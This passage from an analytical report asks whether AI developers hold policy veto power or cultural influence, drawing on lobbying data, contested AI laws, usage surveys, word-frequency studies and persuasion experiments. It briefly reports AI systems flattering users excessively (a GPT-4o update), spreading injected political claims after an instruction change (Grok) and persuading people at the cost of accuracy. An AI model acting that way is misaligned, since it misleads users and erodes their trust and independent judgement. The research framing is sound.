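Even when an agency responds to a comment, it may not change the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. *DOCKET* (2026) tests how often the wording of comments reaches final rules on any subject. A language model classified 1,000 sets, each containing a comment, a proposed provision and a final provision. It labelled 13.8 percent as cases where the agency adopted the comment's wording and 35.4 percent as cases where the agency rejected the comment's suggestion. A human checker agreed with 80 percent of the adoption labels, which would reduce that figure to about 11 percent.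 A developer whose requests regularly succeeded three or four times as often would deserve a closer look, though it might be making requests that agencies already favoured.

In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Dinesh compared seven companies' comments with the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025. Some matches were specific. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the administration promised in the plan to explore one. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental reviews, and the plan included some. Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted some loosening of export controls, but the plan called for stricter enforcement.

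Dinesh argues that Meta probably had a heavy influence on the plan's support for open-weight models, because none of the other six companies discussed the subject. This would be a rare example of one developer's influence, but the comparison leaves out most respondents. IAPP's *AI in every home* counted about 755 organisations among some 10,000 respondents. One was Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models and which also asked the government to support them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 had also given officials a reason to want strong American open models. Dinesh also treats the duty to consider comments as evidence that the matches are not coincidental, but an official can consider a comment and then do what they already intended.

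Estimates of lobbying success can depend as much on which clauses a researcher examines as on which companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (January 2026) compared lobbying demands with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight changes it examined were close to the positions of large technology companies. To estimate the companies' overall success rate, a researcher would also have to count the demands that the Commission ignored.

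### Lobbying spending

US lobbying reports for July to September 2026 show record spending by several AI companies. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These total $5.79 million, while the headline's $7.5 million comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting differences. Nvidia used the tax law's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

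Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. The company registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Through the third quarter, the totals were $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Among older companies, Google usually spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft $2 million or more, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

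These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Dinesh used data from the research group OpenSecrets to count how many of the bills each company lobbied on mentioned AI or a related term in their titles:

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2020 to mid-2025 | Bills lobbied on in 2024 | AI-related bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $90.9 million | 43 | 11 (26%) |
| Amazon | $84.5 million | 108 | 7 (6%) |
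| Google | $58.2 million | 103 | 22 (21%) |
| Microsoft | $44.2 million | 126 | 30 (24%) |
| OpenAI | $2.6 million | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Nvidia | $2.2 million | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Anthropic | $1.4 million | 4 | 4 (100%) |

If Google still spent $3 million a quarter and divided it evenly among the bills it lobbied on, about $640,000 would go to AI, less than half of what OpenAI declared. This is a rough illustration, because some bills get far more attention than others and a defence bill can contain important AI clauses without mentioning AI in its title.

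In the European Union, companies declare their lobbying costs in a public register, usually as a range. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That total includes lobbying on privacy, competition and online advertising as well as AI. SOMO, which campaigns against corporate power, describes the technology industry as the EU's largest corporate lobbying force.

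### Election spending

Much larger sums go to elections than to lobbying. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money directly to candidates. The largest AI-related one, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who favour light, national AI rules. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees by February 2026, mainly for state elections. That month Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

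Attributing this money to developers takes some judgement. Brockman donated personally, so counting his gifts as OpenAI's would add millions to the company's total, while leaving them out would ignore donations by one of its most senior executives. Groups like Public First Action can also spend on politics without disclosing all their donors. Anthropic's donation is public because the company announced it.

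The donations also went to opposing sides. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying all the money is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's donation is a counterexample, although Leading the Future had raised about six times that amount.

### Why spending is a weak indicator

Lobbying spending may follow political trouble instead of preventing it. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon. In June the government used export controls to stop the spread of its Fable model, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Anthropic was outspending OpenAI, but it was the one that faced both the Pentagon dispute and the export controls. Ranking the two companies by spending alone would put Anthropic's influence above OpenAI's, which is wrong or at least hard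 to defend.

Declared spending also doesn't reveal what a company wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a bill in a lobbying report does not show whether the company supported or opposed each part of it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation.

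Research on other industries has found similar results. Dür describes a US project that followed 98 political issues and found that a group's financial resources were a weak predictor of success. Business groups did only slightly better than others. One reason may be that heavy spending by one side prompts heavy spending by the other. Another is that defending the status quo is often cheap, so a company may win while spending very little.

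Low lobbying spending is not evidence of weakness either. Anthropic's third-quarter spending, annualized, was about 0.01% of its revenue run rate. It could spend ten times as much and still use only about 0.1%.

Election spending has similar problems, because a committee can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who were already likely to win. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (2025) argues that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future imitates, owed much of its influence to marketing, and that the evidence that it swung elections is weak. But legislators may still avoid a bill because they believe Fairshake can unseat them. Researchers could detect this by interviewing legislators, or by checking whether those in close races withdrew support for AI bills after a committee threatened to spend against them.

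### Who won the fights over AI rules

A list of contested rules is more useful than a list of lobbying payments because it shows what happened when developers disagreed with legislators or each other.

| Rule | Developers' positions | Outcome | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024): safety plans and liability for the most expensive models | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version; Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it | A coalition of opponents |
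| EU code of practice (2025) | Google, Meta and Microsoft sought weaker terms; Meta refused to sign | In use, with weaker terms than the second draft | A coalition won changes; Meta's refusal did not stop the code |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules in some form; Anthropic opposed the moratorium | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | A coalition of opponents, most of them outside the industry |
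| California SB 53 (2025): published safety policies and incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead; trade groups opposed it | Signed | Supporters |
| New York RAISE Act (2025): similar duties | Trade groups and investors opposed it; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version the governor agreed to | Signed after changes that brought it closer to SB 53 | A coalition won changes |
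| Delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules (2026) | Mistral joined dozens of other European companies in asking for a pause; US companies' trade groups also favoured delay | The EU postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028 | A coalition |
| White House accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed | Voluntary commitments | No contest |

No row shows a developer blocking a rule on its own, which would be the most direct evidence of an effective veto. A few rows come close enough to need explaining.

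Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the clearest defeat of a major AI bill. Three of the largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, wanted the veto, as did a16z, many start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Nobody has shown that he would have signed it if any one of the three developers had stayed silent.

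An earlier stage of the same bill is better evidence of one company's influence. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a new state agency and the penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. In August the bill's author, Scott Wiener, made many of these changes and publicly credited Anthropic with proposing some of them. Most comparisons of comments and policies measure preference attainment without any such acknowledgement from the decision-maker.

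Anthropic probably had unusual bargaining power because it was a major developer that might still be persuaded to support the bill. Wiener had less reason to make concessions to companies that would oppose it anyway. But other critics had asked for some of the same changes, and Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. The episode suggests that one developer helped rewrite a bill, but not that the bill needed its agreement to advance.

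The Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic's opposition cannot have been decisive there. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban while several of his largest competitors wanted to override state laws, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to it. An investigator who looked only at developers could easily mistake the ban's failure for one company's victory, and therefore has to ask whether the company stood alone among everyone involved in the dispute.

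The moratorium's failure is also evidence that the industry as a whole does not hold a veto. Transformer notes that the moratorium's supporters could not get even 50 votes in the Senate, and Fakti.bg reports that AI companies had still not persuaded Congress to ban state rules by July 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding. His executive order gave companies part of what they wanted, but it cannot repeal state laws.

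Companies that fail to block one AI law can still gain from the fight over another, as happened with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, so opponents of the earlier bill may have influenced its successor. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that weakened it, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She may have been responding to lobbying, but SB 53 was law by then, and having similar rules in two large states is also a reasonable goal.

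Bills that stall are harder to classify than vetoed ones. In 2025 California legislators introduced SB 813, which would have let private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers some legal protection, and AB 1405, which would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither became law that year. A governor has to explain a veto, but California's appropriations committees can hold back a bill without giving a reason. If no developer's name appears in the record of a stalled bill, there may have been no objection from developers, or one may have objected privately.

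### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed at the White House to use internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, so a company could refuse to join or later break its promises without having to block a law.

The accord could still be part of a successful effort to avoid regulation. Governments sometimes accept voluntary commitments in place of a law, and companies may offer them for that reason. Evidence of this would be a binding proposal that lost support after September, with legislators citing the accord. Even then, the benefit would have gone to all six companies that signed. If companies publish audits under the accord, though, legislators may find it easier to make audits compulsory because the industry can no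 longer call them impractical.

An investigator would need the earlier drafts to learn whether any one company had a veto over the terms, because a unanimous signing ceremony would not reveal one. If one developer refused to accept a clause and the White House removed it to keep that developer's signature, the removal would be good evidence of a veto.

### Refusing to sign or comply

Meta rejected the EU code of practice in July 2025. Google and xAI signed soon afterwards, though xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both had strong reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's April 2026 list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

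Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the AI Act. It still has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission has said that non-signatories may face more requests for information. Meta avoided some commitments that remained in force for its competitors. The rule survived in this case, which is the closest in the table to a large US developer acting alone.

Developers may have influenced the code more by threatening not to sign it than by refusing to. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a civil society representative who thought the code would be "a joke" if the large developers stayed out, so the drafters had to offer them enough to join. Meta's chief lobbyist warned in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes. The third draft contained many of the changes the industry wanted. Meta still refused to sign, but the changes may have helped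 persuade Google.

A company can also threaten to withdraw its products. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. Such threats are evidence of an effective veto only if officials weaken the rule for fear of losing the product. If officials leave the rule unchanged and customers move to a competitor, the outcome shows the company's weakness.

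The definition of an effective veto includes keeping a rule from being enforced, so how regulators respond when a company breaks a binding rule is a separate test. A company that ignores a law and pays the fine has not shown much power. If regulators repeatedly choose not to act against one company while punishing others for the same conduct, they may be afraid of it, or they may think the case against it would be harder to win. There has been too little enforcement so far to compare how companies are treated, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

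### Rules that nobody proposed

All these methods start with a published proposal, so they miss rules that officials abandoned earlier. Dür warns that a sample of the Commission's proposals will understate influence for this reason.

Some rules that were never adopted can be identified from earlier proposals. A government may announce a law and then fail to introduce it, or a consultation paper may contain an idea that the bill omits. In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. Birhane and colleagues cite the delay of the UK's AI bill as one sign of the industry's influence. The government may also have wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States, or had more urgent bills to pass.

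Even without a public fight, it would be good evidence of a developer's veto if several governments considered the same clause, only those that relied heavily on that developer dropped it, and internal emails showed that their officials feared its reaction. Freedom-of-information requests can uncover such emails, though often years later. Interviewing former officials is faster, but they may exaggerate how close their own proposals came to succeeding.

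## Cultural reach: surveys, text traces and experiments

A developer could also influence laws without lobbying, by changing public opinion. For this to work, many people would have to use its product, the product would have to change how they write or think, and the developer would have to be able to steer that change. Surveys measure use fairly well, and controlled experiments and studies of text and speech show that chatbots affect their users. There is much less evidence that any developer has deliberately steered its users' language or opinions.

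### How many people use each chatbot

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) quotes the same figure from Sam Altman, who said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week. That is about one in seven people in the world. CTV News reports that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February and that competition delayed it in reaching a billion active users. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they may count someone with separate home and work accounts twice.

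Independent surveys also put ChatGPT first, but by a smaller margin than its maker does. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, and *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results by chatbot. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) presents the latest survey from the institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The polling firm YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries for it in August and September, according to *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (ECO, 2026).

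| Chatbot | US adults who ever use it (Pew) | People who used it in the past week (Reuters Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 44% | 34% |
| Gemini (Google) | 24% | 24% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | – |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 8% | – |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6% | 7% |

ChatGPT's lead has lasted, and its audience is growing. A year earlier, Pew found that 34 percent of US adults had used it, although Pew has since changed the wording of the question. The 2025 edition of the other survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), put weekly use across six countries at 22 percent. The choice of population matters a lot, since Anthropic had the most paying businesses in Ramp's data but reaches few members of the public.

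The percentages in Pew's table add up to 116, including 3 percent of adults who use the chatbot Character.ai. About half of US adults use any chatbot, so the average user must have tried more than two. Someone who uses two chatbots can compare their answers, which makes it harder for either developer to control what that person reads.

Surveys of chatbot use also miss much of Google's reach. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, far more than use ChatGPT. Google handles most searches, so its models probably write most of these summaries. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 57 percent of people had come across AI in a search engine in the previous week. Google may therefore be ahead of OpenAI in how many people read its AI-written text, although OpenAI is clearly ahead in how many people choose to open its chatbot.

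In an announcement from earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. It also claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest app, and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both claims about time could be exactly true only if nobody used a third app. If the comparison with all other apps is correct, ChatGPT accounts for 80 percent of the time people spend in AI apps. That would be a much larger lead than the surveys suggest, but the surveys and OpenAI's figure could both be right if ChatGPT's users are more active than Gemini's.

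### Media power

Economists who study the press have a way to combine audience size with time spent. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. The measure starts from each person's attention to a source:

attention to the source = hours spent on that source / hours spent on all sources

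A source's attention share is the average of this fraction over all voters, including those who never use the source.

*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the measure with an imaginary country of 20 million people. Two television channels each have 10 million viewers. The first channel's viewers get all their news from it. Half the second channel's viewers split their time equally between it and a newspaper, and the other half split theirs equally among four sources.

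- The first channel has all the attention of 10 million people, so its attention share is 10/20, or 50 percent.
- The second channel has half the attention of 5 million people and a quarter of the attention of another 5 million. Its attention share is (2.5 + 1.25)/20, or 18.75 percent.

The two channels would have equal ratings, but the first could mislead its viewers much more easily because they hear from nobody else. If a quarter of voters believe whatever they hear and choose one of their sources at random to follow, the first channel could swing up to 12.5 percent of the vote and the second up to about 4.7 percent. A channel would reach these limits only if it tried to manipulate its viewers and none of them noticed.

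Real estimates are less precise because surveys rarely record how long people spend with each source. For each country, Kennedy and Prat (2019) tabulated which sources each person followed, then divided that person's attention equally among them. In all 36 countries they studied, at least one media organisation had an attention share of 8 percent or more, according to Columbia Business School. Regulators have used similar figures. When Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to take over Sky in 2017, the UK competition authority calculated that Sky and Murdoch's newspapers would together have about 10 percent of the country's attention to news. It recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News.

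By this measure, chatbots have little power over news so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 percent of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, and that 1 percent called it their main source. If ChatGPT were the only chatbot these people used, and they all divided their attention equally between it and three other news sources, OpenAI's attention share would be 2.5 percent. That is well below the 8 percent that at least one organisation reaches in every country Kennedy and Prat studied.

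This share could grow, though the trend is uneven. The Reuters Institute's main annual survey found that use of chatbots for news was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States (Press Gazette, 2026). But its later survey found that 12 percent of Americans had used AI for news in the past week, close to CNN's online reach, according to ECO.

The index also fits chatbots imperfectly because it treats each source as having its own reporting, whereas a chatbot often summarises other people's. Readers can check the summary by following its links. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, and about 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often followed the links, though people may overstate how often they do this. The institute also found that 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17 percent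 of non-users.

A bigger problem is that news is a small part of chatbot use. In six countries, 38 percent of people used AI to find information, but only 9 percent used it for news. An index of attention to news would miss a student who asks ChatGPT to explain the causes of a war, or a manager who has it write every email. Researchers could calculate a similar share for help with writing, but they would need to know how much of each person's writing involves a chatbot and which developer's chatbot it is.

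### Words that chatbots favour

Researchers can look for signs of chatbot use in what people publish, instead of asking them whether they use chatbots. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Their method resembles how epidemiologists estimate pandemic deaths, by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected in a normal year.

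For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, before most scientists had a chatbot, and extended the trend to 2024. Suppose a word appeared in 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1 percent in 2022. The expected figure for 2024 would be 1.3 percent. If the actual figure was 5.0 percent, the excess is 3.7 percentage points, and at least that share of abstracts probably contain the word because of a chatbot.

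In 2024, "delves" appeared in abstracts more than 25 times as often as expected. Common words such as "potential" and "crucial" increased by a smaller factor, but the increase affected many more abstracts. From a combination of such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that chatbots had helped to write at least 13.5 percent of the year's abstracts, and about 40 percent in some groups of papers. The true figures are probably higher, because many chatbot-edited abstracts contain none of these words.

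This pattern is hard to explain without chatbots. The Covid pandemic also changed medical vocabulary quickly, but the new words were mostly nouns for new subjects, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject. However, the study measures how many abstracts scientists wrote with a chatbot's help, and a scientist who pastes in a chatbot's sentence has not necessarily started to think or write differently.

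Speech is better evidence of a change in people's own habits. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) identified words that ChatGPT uses much more than people do, then tracked them in recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first version used about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that some of the words, including "delve" and "adept", became up to about 50 percent more common within 18 months. A later version covered about 360,000 talks and 770,000 podcast episodes and again found an abrupt increase after the release.

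A 50 percent increase affects little of what anyone says. If speakers used a word twice in every million words before ChatGPT, they would now use it three times. Some speakers, particularly in the academic talks, may also have been reading from scripts that a chatbot had edited.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, tried to exclude scripted speech by analysing 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts about science and technology. Words associated with chatbots became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. This makes it less likely that the increase came from podcasters discussing different subjects. But hosts of technology podcasts probably use chatbots more than most people do, so the general public's speech may have changed less.

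These traces can also disappear. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in academic abstracts soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept spreading. Scientists may have started deleting "delve", or newer models may have used it less. Someone who tracked only the famous words would wrongly conclude that scientists were giving up chatbots.

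### Can researchers tie a trace to one developer?

These word counts cannot show which developer's model a writer used. The timing suggests OpenAI, because ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot in 2023, when the words began to spread. But other developers' models favour many of the same words, so the case for crediting OpenAI weakens as people use those models more.

One reason for the shared vocabulary is how developers train chatbots. They pay people to compare answers, then adjust the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a model from Meta and imitated this process in an experiment. Participants tended to prefer versions of a text that contained certain words the model overused. Chatbots from several companies could therefore overuse the same words because the companies' raters have similar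 tastes, even if the companies don't copy each other.

Complete answers are much easier to trace than single words. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek) had written a text. The program was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. It still did far better than guessing after another model had rewritten or translated the texts.

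In principle, a researcher could run such a program on press releases, school essays or bills and estimate each developer's share of AI-written text. The results would be less reliable than in the laboratory because real documents mix a chatbot's sentences with a person's, and researchers would have to retrain the program for each new model. To test the program, they would need real documents whose writers had recorded which chatbot they used and how much of its text they changed.

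An interruption to one developer's service could provide better evidence. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023 because of a dispute with the country's data-protection authority. If the words it uses unusually often had become less common in Italian documents that month but not in documents from neighbouring countries, that would be evidence of ChatGPT's influence in particular. But too few people may have been using it in 2023 for the drop to show, and some Italians got around the block. A similar interruption today would be more informative, although users could now switch to another chatbot that writes in much the same way.

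### Experiments on writing and opinion

Controlled experiments avoid the attribution problem because the researchers choose the model. They can also measure whether a model changes people's opinions as well as their words.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential experiment, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had been set to favour one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey also moved in that direction. Most of them did not notice that the assistant was biased.

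This experiment clearly demonstrates steering on a small scale, since the researchers deliberately changed the model and users' opinions moved. But they surveyed users immediately after the writing task, on a question about which many people have no firm opinion. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later tested more divisive subjects with more than 2,500 people and found similar shifts in opinion. Warning participants about the bias did not prevent these shifts.

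A model can also influence writing without being asked to take a side. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people, about half from India and half from the United States, to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions often read as if the writer were American, with pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival.

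With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. A simple program could tell the two groups' essays apart about 91 percent of the time when participants wrote alone and about 84 percent when they had help. The Indian participants also gained less speed from the suggestions, partly because they had to correct more of them. The study is small and does not show whether the Indian participants would keep writing this way without the tool. The effect could result from training a model mostly on American text, without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

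Other evidence suggests that a developer's training choices can affect what its users write. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adjusted using human ratings. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT, but not when written with the original GPT-3.

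However, the loss of variety came from the sentences that InstructGPT supplied, and participants' own sentences stayed as varied as before. Uniform documents therefore may not mean uniform thinking. Jakesch and colleagues did find a change in opinions, but their assistant's suggestions supported one side throughout, unlike those of an ordinary writing tool.

### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments test the most worrying possibility, that a model could change many people's political opinions on request. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 political issues. Many of the researchers worked at the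 UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or at the University of Oxford.

Leading models moved people's ratings by roughly 10 points, and 36 to 42 percent of the change remained a month later. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions by as much as 27 percent. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

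Two results help in judging whether one developer could have special power over opinion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released several months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than three points. OpenAI did not say it had tried to make the later version more persuasive, so a developer may change its influence over users without meaning to. But the researchers also trained a small open-weight model from Meta to be about as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. Organisations other than the largest developer can therefore have a persuasive model, although few could put one in front of a billion people.

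*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because they cost the participant something.

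These experiments show what a model can do when told to persuade, which is different from what happens in ordinary use. Participants were paid to discuss politics, whereas many people would close a chatbot that kept arguing for a policy they had not asked about. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which would push people with different opinions further apart instead of toward the developer's view. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side, perhaps through another developer's chatbot.

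### Similar models from different developers

If every developer's model writes in much the same way, uniform writing is poor evidence that one developer dominates. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as for a story or a slogan. They then had each of 25 models answer a sample of 100 requests, 50 times per request.

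The researchers measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. A score near 1 means that two answers are almost the same. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in different countries, were one of the most similar pairs, at 0.81. When asked for a metaphor about time, nearly all the models described it as either a river or a weaver.

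This is consistent with the finding that a program can tell chatbots apart 97 percent of the time, because that program could rely on small habits of wording and formatting, while the similarity score mostly reflects meaning. Two chatbots can both compare time to a river but phrase the comparison differently.

Similarity between models weakens the case for a dominant developer, because users who switched from ChatGPT to a rival would get much the same ideas. If OpenAI closed and its users moved to Gemini, for example, the metaphors about time would probably not become more varied. The influence comes from something the developers share, perhaps similar training data or raters with similar tastes, which no single company controls.

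Similarity between models could be a sign of dominance if most developers learned from one company's outputs, because that company's style could then spread to people who had never used its products. Some developers train their models on text written by a competitor's model, and many web pages used for training now contain chatbot text. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024. To test for this kind of spread, researchers could check whether a new habit appears in one developer's models first and in rivals' models several months later. A habit that appeared in all of them at about the same time would more likely have a common source.

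Uniform answers from AI models can be harmful even if no company is dominant. A person who consults three chatbots may believe they have three independent opinions when they have something closer to one. Prat's index has the same problem because it treats sources with different owners as independent. If five developers each had a fifth of people's attention but their models gave nearly the same answers, the index would show a diverse market even though any shared mistake or bias would reach everyone. Training models to give more varied answers, or training them on writing from more countries, might fix this, but breaking up the largest developer would not.

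### What would show steering

To show that a developer can steer its users, an investigator would need evidence that the developer deliberately changed a model, that the model's users then changed measurably, and that a rival's users did not change in a similar way. The comparison matters because language and opinion change for many other reasons.

Suppose a developer adjusts its model to use a particular phrase. Before the change, the phrase appears in 2.0 percent of the emails that its users write without help. Three months later it appears in 3.5 percent. Over the same period, the figure for users of a rival's model rises from 2.0 to 2.4 percent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

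(3.5 − 2.0) − (2.4 − 2.0) = 1.1 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the developer had left its model alone. The case would be stronger if the phrase became less common again after the developer reversed the change.

Developers change their models often enough to provide test cases. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and began to withdraw it three days later. Researchers with access to conversations could have checked whether users became more confident in their opinions that week. But the update was probably available too briefly to have a lasting effect, and OpenAI had not intended the flattery.

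An incident at xAI came closer to deliberate steering. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The incident shows that a person with the right access can quickly change what a chatbot tells a very large audience. But users noticed almost immediately, many ridiculed the answers, and no published evidence shows that their opinions changed. A subtler change would be harder to notice but might also have a smaller effect.

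Users can also limit how a developer shapes its chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model's personality that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. A developer that made its chatbot noticeably preachy might lose users to other chatbots they already use.

Long experiments could answer the question more reliably than accidents. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to use one of three developers' chatbots for six months, and test their writing and opinions without a chatbot before and after. If the groups became less alike, the developers' choices would matter. If they all changed in the same direction, the cause would more likely be something the chatbots share. Large developers can already run such experiments on their own users by giving different people different versions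 of a model, but outside researchers cannot see the results unless the developer publishes them.

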